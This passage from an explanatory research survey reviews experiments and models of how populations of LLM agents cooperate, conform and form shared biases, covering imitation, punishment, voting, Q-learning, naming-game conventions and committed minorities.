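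Over ten generations, average earnings rose for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not reliably for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and they fell slightly for GPT-4o. Three of the five Claude runs succeeded. In those runs, agents gave away between 50% and 54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation can't develop when initial giving is below some threshold, although five runs are too few to locate one.

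Selection explains only part of Claude's success. In six generations of its best run, the surviving agents had been more generous than those that dropped out. New Claude agents also often wrote more generous strategies than the ones they had read, while new GPT-4o agents wrote less generous ones. Measuring how much selection and the new agents' strategies each contributed would require comparing new agents against a fixed set of partners.

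All three of those models are now old. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four newer ones in a repeated prisoner's dilemma: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompt styles. Pairs of strategies then played 1,000 rounds.

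Each population had 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. The populations evolved by a Moran process, in which one agent at a time copies the attitude of another, and agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied, until everyone had the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar ran each setting 500 times, in some cases with a 10% chance that a player's move would flip by mistake. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over, as a range across the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

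| Aggressive agents at the start | Mistakes | Aggressive wins expected by chance | Aggressive wins observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | None | 33% | 2% to 27% |
| 4 of 12 | 10% | 33% | 14% to 40% |
| 8 of 12 | None | 67% | 12% to 65% |
| 8 of 12 | 10% | 67% | 52% to 77% |

Without mistakes, aggression always won less often than expected by chance, even when two thirds of the agents started out aggressive. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which a defector loses its partner's future cooperation. With GPT-5.4 Mini's default strategies, cooperative agents averaged 3.0 per round against each other and aggressive agents averaged about 1.1 against cooperative ones, so agents that copy success would copy the cooperators.

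Mistakes removed much of this advantage. In each of the two settings with mistakes, aggressive agents won more often than chance in three of the 12 combinations. Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategies also tended to help aggressive agents. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised their average payoff from 61% to 91% of what cooperative agents earned, and their wins rose from 2% to 23% in the balanced setting without mistakes.

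The paper's main result is that the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the 12 combinations. The rate of aggressive wins is more informative, because cooperative and neutral strategies behave so similarly that chance largely decides which of them wins. For example, in the follow-up *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four Chinese models and had a single outside model translate all their strategies into code. The cooperative attitude won most often in six of the 12 combinations with that translator and in nine with a different one.

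With the default prompt, the aggressive attitude won between 1% (Qwen3-Max) and 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) of the time. The average was 5%, the same as for the four Western models. Each model was tested with one set of 75 strategies per prompt, so a new set might change how the companies rank.

Zúñiga Bolívar notes an apparent conflict with Willis and colleagues, who found that copying success led to selfish populations, and leaves open whether the copying rule or the population size explains the conflict. The difference between the games probably matters more. A player in a pair can punish its partner's defection by defecting in return, and it has 1,000 rounds to do so. In an anonymous group of 64, the same response also hurts 62 other players and barely affects the defector.

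### Adding punishment or a vote

Large groups might need a way to target defectors or agree on limits. The few experiments that add such institutions to populations of language models suggest that they matter more for cooperation than copying does.

Vallinder and Hughes also let donors punish recipients by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished in only 0.06% of encounters, and its average earnings went up. Gemini 1.5 Flash punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. The threat of punishment may support cooperation, but frequent punishment destroys the gains.

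*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of learning from successful peers from the effect of voting on a rule. The agents fished from a shared stock, had to consume a fixed amount each round, and could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. No prompt stated how actions translated into payoffs. In the full version, agents read about the actions and outcomes of a few peers. Each agent also proposed a rule for the group, such as a limit on fishing, and the agents voted on which one to adopt.

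The researchers then removed one or both of these features and counted how many rounds a population lasted before the stock ran out or an agent starved. They stopped any run that reached 50 rounds. The averages below cover three models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B) in rich and harsh environments, with selfish, altruistic and mixed starting attitudes.

| What agents had besides their own experience | Average rounds survived |
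|---|---|
| Neither feature | 16.2 |
| Information about peers only | 17.6 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

(The last figure follows from the overall average of 21.0 if each version had the same number of runs.)

Information about peers thus added little more than one round by itself, and populations that could vote lasted about four rounds longer without it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may imitate whoever has done well in the short run, which in a fishery may be whoever has overfished. Voting worked best among agents with selfish starting attitudes, whose populations lasted 38 rounds on average when they could vote but had no peer information. Results varied by model. With voting alone, GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds while the other two models averaged 32.3, and Gupta and colleagues report that GPT-4o benefited from having both voting and peer information.

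These results are weaker evidence about payoff-biased imitation than they seem. The language models read about their peers but were not required to copy them, so the experiment tests the effect of information about success. Survival is also an imperfect measure of cooperation, because a population could fail if its members fished too little and one starved. This sometimes happened to altruistic agents when fish were plentiful.

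The comparison doesn't show what punishment contributed either, because the researchers did not remove it for the language models. They removed it only in a simulation with programmed agents that copied one another by the Fermi rule. When they switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation declined quickly and the stock ran out sooner.

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, combined punishment with explicit payoff-biased imitation. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B ate in groups of four and split the bill equally. Ordering the cheap meal counted as cooperation and ordering the expensive one as defection. Each agent had one of four strategies:

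| Strategy | Orders the cheap meal | Punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant cooperator | Only after someone has punished it | Nobody |
| Easy-going cooperator | Always | Nobody |
| Cooperator-punisher | Always | Defectors |
| Moralist | Always | Defectors and those who fail to punish |

After each meal, agents compared payoffs and could switch strategies according to the Fermi rule. The researchers tried two starting mixtures of strategies. When they let the language model decide how much punishment reduced payoffs, reluctant cooperators took over both populations. When punishing lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and being punished lowered it by 3 or 6, moralists and cooperator-punishers displaced the reluctant cooperators in all four runs.

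Copying therefore spread whichever strategy the costs favoured and did not support cooperation by itself. The language models contributed little to this result, because they carried out their assigned strategies without error in the ordering stage and the formula decided which agents switched strategies. Each setting was run only once, for ten meals.

The experiment is also a poor test of whether second-order free riders undermine punishment, as they did among the payoff-biased imitators studied by Guzmán and colleagues. Only one of the eight agents started as an easy-going cooperator. Under random copying, a strategy that starts with one agent in eight eventually disappears seven times out of eight, so its disappearance here is weak evidence about punishment.

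### Learning without copying

A reinforcement learner has no need to see anyone else's success. The standard textbook example is Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. After taking action a in situation s, it revises the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + λ[reward + δ × (best Q in the next situation) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate λ determines how far the estimate moves, and δ is the weight on the future. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random to find out whether another would be better.

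Suppose an agent has six neighbours, four of whom cooperate. If it cooperates, it earns 3 from each cooperating neighbour. If it defects, it earns 5 from each cooperator and 1 from each defector. Its current estimates are 10 for cooperating and 12 for defecting, the learning rate λ is 0.2, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If it tries cooperating, it earns 12. If the next situation is the same, its new estimate for cooperating is 10 + 0.2 × (12 + 0.9 × 12 − 10), or 12.56. This is higher than its estimate for defecting, so the agent cooperates again.

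A payoff-biased imitator in the same position might switch to defection after seeing a defecting neighbour earn more. The Q-learner doesn't find out that defection would have earned 22 until it defects. If its neighbours don't respond to what it does, it will eventually learn to defect, because defecting earns more in every round and doesn't affect the next.

Responsive partners can change this. Take a learner that plays only against tit-for-tat, with the same payoffs per partner and δ at 0.9. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. Defecting forever earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 14 after discounting, and alternating between defection and cooperation is worth about 26. With enough practice, the learner will therefore cooperate. Against a partner that always cooperates, it would learn to defect, which is worth 50.

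Q-learning can thus sustain cooperation for much the same reason that payoff-biased imitation can in repeated games. However, imitators can adopt only behaviours they see around them, so once everyone behaves the same way, only random changes can bring back the missing behaviour. A Q-learner can rediscover cooperation by exploring. It also keeps exploring after it has settled on a strategy, so a population of Q-learners rarely becomes completely uniform. Because each learns from its own rewards, two neighbours can learn opposite behaviours from the same surroundings.

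Designers can also change what a Q-learner learns by changing its reward, for example by adding a bonus for a good reputation. In the example with six neighbours, defecting earns 6 more than cooperating if none cooperate and 12 more if all do. A bonus above 12 for each round of cooperation would make cooperating the better choice whatever the neighbours did. A smaller bonus would help only if few neighbours cooperated or if they reacted to defection.

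### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

No published experiment appears to have tested both conformist copying and payoff-biased imitation on the same AI agents in a social dilemma. *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, by de Curtò and de Zarzà, comes closest. It compares several learning rules on a small-world network of 40 agents with an average of six links each. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds, with the payoffs used above. Under most of the rules, each agent had a probability of cooperating, which began at about 55% on average. In round 30, the researchers set this probability to zero for 15% of the agents.

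| Rule | Cooperation in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, with information on how many neighbours cooperated | 72.8% |
| Mixed rule that includes advice from a language model | 59.5% |
| Move towards the neighbours' average probability of cooperating | 49.5% |
| Choose at random | 49.3% |
| Replicator rule | 45.5% |
| Move towards the neighbours' average, with more weight on high earners | 40.8% |
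| Switch when one's own payoff is too low | 35.3% |
| Copy by the Fermi rule | 11.3% |

Only the mixed rule involved a language model, and the other agents were simple programs. Pure payoff-biased imitation did worst, and giving high earners more weight in the neighbours' average also reduced cooperation. Both results fit earlier models of networks with shortcuts, where defectors can easily invade clusters of cooperators.

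The rule that ignores payoffs did much better than the Fermi rule, but it is not strictly conformist, because an agent whose neighbours cooperate 60% of the time moves towards 60%, not beyond it. This is close to unbiased copying. The result of 49.5% lies between the starting level of 55% and the level of about 47% that the disturbance would have left. Like random choice, the rule preserved existing cooperation but did not increase it.

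De Curtò and de Zarzà describe the Q-learner as an idealised upper bound, but its cooperation rate might also have been lower in a longer run. Cooperation peaked at 97.5% and later fell to 72.8%, so it may still have been declining when the simulation stopped. The agents picked a random action only 10% of the time, and half of those picks would be cooperation, so an agent that started out cooperating would have tried defection by chance only two or three times in 50 rounds. That may have been too few for it to learn the payoff from defecting.

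Information about neighbours may have helped the Q-learners, since it lets an agent respond differently to cooperative and uncooperative surroundings. The agents that switched only when their own payoffs were too low had no such information and cooperated half as much. But the two rules also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of information.

Under the mixed rule, agents move towards their neighbours' average behaviour if the neighbours earn more, adjust to their own payoffs, and take advice from Llama 3.3 70B. In ten repeated runs, this rule ended with 60.8% cooperation, compared with 59.6% when the language model's advice alone determined how agents changed, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adding imitation and payoffs did make the population react to disturbances.

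Part of the mixed rule also favours cooperation by design, because it makes agents more cooperative when their payoff per neighbour is high, whatever they did to earn it. A defector that earns 5 from every neighbour, the most the game allows, moves towards a 92% probability of cooperating. In an ordinary reinforcement learner, the same earnings would reinforce defection. The result also depended on which model gave the advice. Final cooperation was only 33.8% when DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-235B replaced Llama.

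A true majority-copying rule might have given a very different result. If the 40 agents had mixed freely and followed the three-agent rule at full strength, cooperation would have grown from 55% to more than 99% within eight rounds. It would also have recovered within a few rounds after the disturbance cut it to about 85%. Starting from 45% cooperation, almost all the agents would have been defecting after eight rounds. Conformity would therefore look far better than payoff-biased imitation in an experiment that began only at 55%, but both rules would destroy cooperation in one that began only at 45%.

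## Shared biases and committed minorities in conforming AI populations

Large groups often judge better than their members because independent errors tend to cancel out. If 101 agents each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all run the same model and fail on the same questions, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Copies of a model can also share a bias towards a particular word or action. Their individual choices still vary with chance and with their prompts, but adding more copies does not cancel the shared bias. In a population that follows the majority, this bias can determine which word or action the majority adopts.

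### A bias in the majority-following curve

The curve that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to language models treats the two options alike, and its only parameter is the majority force β. To illustrate a shared leaning, suppose that every agent has the same bias, h, towards one behaviour. In a large population where everyone sees everyone else, that behaviour's lead, m, settles at a value where

m = tanh(βm + h)

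In the earlier calculation, the cost of cooperating acted as a bias against cooperation. A bias can also come from a model's training or the labels in a prompt, and it can favour either cooperation or defection.

When h is zero and β is above 1, the population can settle on either behaviour. A large enough bias leaves only one possible outcome. Consensus on the other behaviour disappears once h exceeds

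√(β(β − 1)) − artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh.

| Majority force (β) | Bias that removes the opposing consensus | How often an agent with that bias picks the favoured behaviour at an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 74% |
| 3 | 1.30 | 93% |
| 4 | 2.15 | 99% |

When β is 1.5, a leaning slightly stronger than 60–40 is enough to convert a population in which every agent starts with the other behaviour. When β is 3, the leaning has to be about 93–7.

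A much weaker bias can still decide the outcome in a population that has not yet settled. If β is 3 and h is 0.1, an agent picks the favoured behaviour only 55% of the time at an even split, but the bias lowers that behaviour's tipping share to 47.5%, so a large population that starts evenly split will settle on the favoured behaviour practically every time.

Biases that differ between agents have a much smaller effect than shared ones. When β is 2, if half the agents have a bias of 0.6 towards cooperation and the other half have an equal bias towards defection, about 96% still settle on whichever behaviour was more common at the start. If all the agents share the bias towards cooperation, about 99% end up cooperating, whatever the starting share.

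Strong conformity then keeps a population in whichever behaviour it has settled on. Suppose a population has settled on defection, and its operator rewrites the prompt to give every agent a bias of 0.5 towards cooperation. If β is 1.5, cooperation takes over. If β is 3, more than 99% of agents keep defecting, even though each would cooperate 73% of the time if the population were evenly split.

Small biases can also build up over repeated exchanges. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small open-weight models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing a peer's opinion, then used the measurements to simulate 10,000 agents. With the two smallest models, starting average confidence at 30% or 70% made no difference. These agents' confidence rose by about the same amount on true and false claims, and they ended up confidently believing both. Populations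 simulated from four of the eight models came to believe false claims.

In groups of 12 real agents, changing the network moved final confidence in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. The population tests used only four claims, so they are better evidence that drift can overwhelm starting opinions than of how often this happens.

### A bias that appears only after interaction

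Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, found shared biases that were absent from agents' first choices. They used the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each name a letter at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent's prompt lists its recent interactions, usually the last five, and does not mention a wider population.

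Groups of 24 agents with ten letters to choose from settled on a single letter. This took up to 15 rounds for three of the four models and longer for Llama 2. No central authority picked the letter, and agents gained points only for matching their current partner.

In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents with no history chose each letter about equally often. Even so, Ashery and colleagues report that all 40 Llama 3 groups and all 40 Llama 3.1 groups settled on M, as did 36 of the 40 Llama 2 groups. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 26 of 40 groups settled on M, which is weak evidence of bias because a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

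The bias came from how agents responded to their histories. Suppose a Llama 3.1 agent plays M while its partner plays Q, then plays Q while its partner plays M. After these two failures, it chooses M 85% of the time. If the two letters are swapped, it chooses Q only 45% of the time. A model that treated the letters alike would produce the same figure in both cases. Every copy of the model therefore had the bias from the start, but it appeared only after the agent had a history of interactions.

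Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be repeating what they have read about such games. They showed the rules to 14 models, most of which recognised a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. Ashery and colleagues point out in their *Reply* (2025) that an agent that knows the game still cannot tell which letter the group will settle on. Every model they questioned also took it for a two-player game. If agents had rigidly kept the first letter that worked, as the models advised, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would not have agreed.

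The reply is convincing about the direction of the bias but less so about agreement, since familiarity with coordination games may well help agents to match. The objection would be stronger in a social dilemma, because the prisoner's dilemma has famous answers that a model could recall.

### Larger groups make the bias decisive

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used simulations to study larger populations. They first recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five interactions, then simulated agents that chose words with these probabilities. They used four models and 11 pairs of words with known social biases.

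Interaction changed individual biases in three ways, which the following examples from groups of 24 Llama 3.1 agents illustrate.

| Word pair | Single agents | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| American, Mexican | Prefer "Mexican" | Prefer "Mexican" more strongly |
| White, African | No preference | Prefer "African" |
| Straight, gay | Prefer "straight" | Prefer "gay" |

The reversal in the last row appeared only in groups of six or more. The direction of a group's bias also depended on the model. When choosing between "her" and "his", populations of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his". Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

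As groups grew, the outcome became more predictable. Choosing between "White" and "African", GPT-4o agents settled on "African" 60% of the time in groups of three, 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100 and practically always in groups of 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Large Llama populations never agreed on a word for two of the word pairs.

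The majority-following curve may explain why population size matters. In the example with a tipping share of 47.5%, if each agent starts with either behaviour at equal odds, the favoured behaviour starts above its tipping share about 60% of the time in a group of 24 and 94% of the time in a group of 1,000, because larger groups usually start closer to an even split. The comparison is only approximate, since agents in the naming game respond to their own histories instead of the whole group's behaviour. But Flint and colleagues reach a similar explanation from their own equations. For many word pairs, either word is stable once everyone uses it, but large populations that start without any history reliably end up with the same one.

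Results from a trial with a few agents can therefore be misleading. If groups of ten cooperated in seven runs out of ten, a population of thousands might cooperate every time, or never if the bias reversed with size. Mixing models with opposite leanings might weaken the bias, but Flint and colleagues simulated only populations made up of copies of one model.

### Public support and private opposition

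A population can also settle on a norm that most of its members privately reject, because each believes that the others accept it. This is called pluralistic ignorance. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, tried to reproduce it with groups of 20 agents, using eight models and 100 scenarios, such as a company's order to return to the office. YS instructed 16 agents in each group to oppose the policy privately and four to support it. The agents then discussed it in front of one another.

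Between 64% (GPT-4o-mini) and 94% (Kimi-K2.7) of the dissenters did not oppose the policy in public. Much of this result was built into the prompt, which assigned the dissenters their private belief, suggested that most others supported the policy, and gave them the goal of "fitting in". When YS removed the last two elements, the range across models was 52% to 92%. The effect of removing them varied widely:

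| Model | Full prompt | Without the suggested consensus or the goal of fitting in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 70% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 94% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 89% |

YS concludes that conformity comes from the interaction, not the instructions. This fits Kimi and DeepSeek better than Llama, for which the instructions clearly mattered a lot. Even the shorter prompt apparently described who had endorsed the policy, and the scenarios deliberately attached social penalties to dissent. The keyword scoring also counted neutral statements as conforming. Human raters found more conformity than the keyword scoring did, but they checked only GPT-4o-mini. The study shows that agents often leave an assigned opinion unspoken, which is different from hiding a belief they formed themselves.

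The discussions did mislead the agents about one another. YS later asked dissenters running three of the models to estimate how many members privately opposed the policy. Their average estimates, by model, were 66%, 49% and 42%, while the true figure was 80%. Agents that follow the majority can respond only to the majority they perceive, so a population could keep defecting even if most members would cooperate once they knew others were willing.

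One open dissenter rarely changed this. YS inserted a message that voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them. Opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, but in at most 26% with any other model. When the message said that several others privately agreed, that share rose from 9% to 47% for Llama. Opposition in Kimi's groups never rose by more than 30 points, even when the message said that an anonymous poll had found 80% opposed.

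### How many committed agents it takes

A committed minority is a group of agents that always behaves the same way, whatever the others do. Ashery and colleagues added such agents to populations that had already agreed on a letter and counted how many it took to convert everyone else. The "favoured" letter in the table is M, which groups tended to choose by themselves.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn the favoured letter | Needed to overturn the other letter |
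|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%. The models' thresholds can be higher or lower than that, and for three models, which one it is depends on the letter the group has adopted. Llama 3.1 groups that started with everyone using Q switched to M without any committed agents.

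These thresholds also depend on how long the experimenters wait. For three of the models, Ashery and colleagues counted only conversions within 30 rounds. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates programmed agents that copy the majority of their neighbours, while committed agents move around the network. In many settings, the committed minority eventually converted everyone, so its size mainly affected how long this took.

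On a network, the position of the committed agents can matter more than their number. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents playing the naming game, using the probabilities recorded in the earlier study. On a network with large hubs, the median threshold was 3% when committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had few links.

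When committed agents were placed at random, the network's effect depended on the model. With GPT-4o, they typically had to make up 17% of a well-mixed population to overturn the favoured word, but only 12% of a network where each agent had four neighbours. With Llama 3.1, the network raised the threshold from 24% to 31%.

This seems to contradict Dhayalkar, who found that the network hardly mattered and that committed agents did not win others over. In those simulations, 10% of agents stayed 95% confident in a claim. These agents moved the population's average confidence by at most 15 percentage points, but often prevented agreement. With Llama 3.1, the share of runs that ended in agreement fell from 100% to 0%.

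Differences between the tasks could explain the conflict. The naming game rewards agents for matching and gives them only two choices, whereas agents that discuss a claim gain nothing by agreeing and can settle on any level of confidence. A 10% minority is also below many of the thresholds that Passaro and colleagues measured.

### Committed cooperators and committed defectors

No agent could gain by defecting in any of these coordination and opinion tasks. An agent that abandoned the group's letter lost points, and the discussions about policies and claims had no payoffs. The experiments therefore don't show whether a shared bias towards cooperation would last if agents could gain by exploiting cooperators.

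The thresholds for committed minorities are especially hard to apply to a social dilemma. Agents in the naming game benefit from matching a committed agent, whereas agents in a social dilemma can gain by exploiting a committed cooperator. In a one-off donation game with a well-mixed population, agents that copy success will therefore end up defecting, however many committed cooperators there are.

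Agents that follow the majority could respond differently. Suppose a share z of the population always cooperates and the rest follow the biased curve. If m is now the lead of cooperation and h is the bias towards it after subtracting the cost, the population settles where

m = z + (1 − z)·tanh(βm + h)

The table gives the smallest share of committed cooperators needed to convert a population of defectors, depending on how often the other agents would cooperate when cooperation and defection are equally common.

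| Majority force (β) | Would cooperate 60% of the time | 50% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | under 1% | 9% | 18% |
| 2 | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 3 | 20% | 24% | 28% |

Committed cooperators could thus start cooperation among conformists, which conformity cannot do by itself. If β is 2 and the others would cooperate 40% of the time at an even split, the committed agents need to make up 22% of the population. Once nearly everyone cooperates, the committed agents could drop their commitment, because the share of cooperators would still be well above the tipping share of about 60%.

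In the same population, a minority of 10% committed defectors would be enough to end cooperation, a smaller share than committed cooperators would need to start it. The defectors' threshold comes from the 60% column because the other agents would defect 60% of the time at an even split. Stronger conformity narrows the gap between the two thresholds. At a β of 3, it takes 28% to start cooperation and 20% to end it. Like the earlier calculation, these figures assume that β stays the same when cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff.
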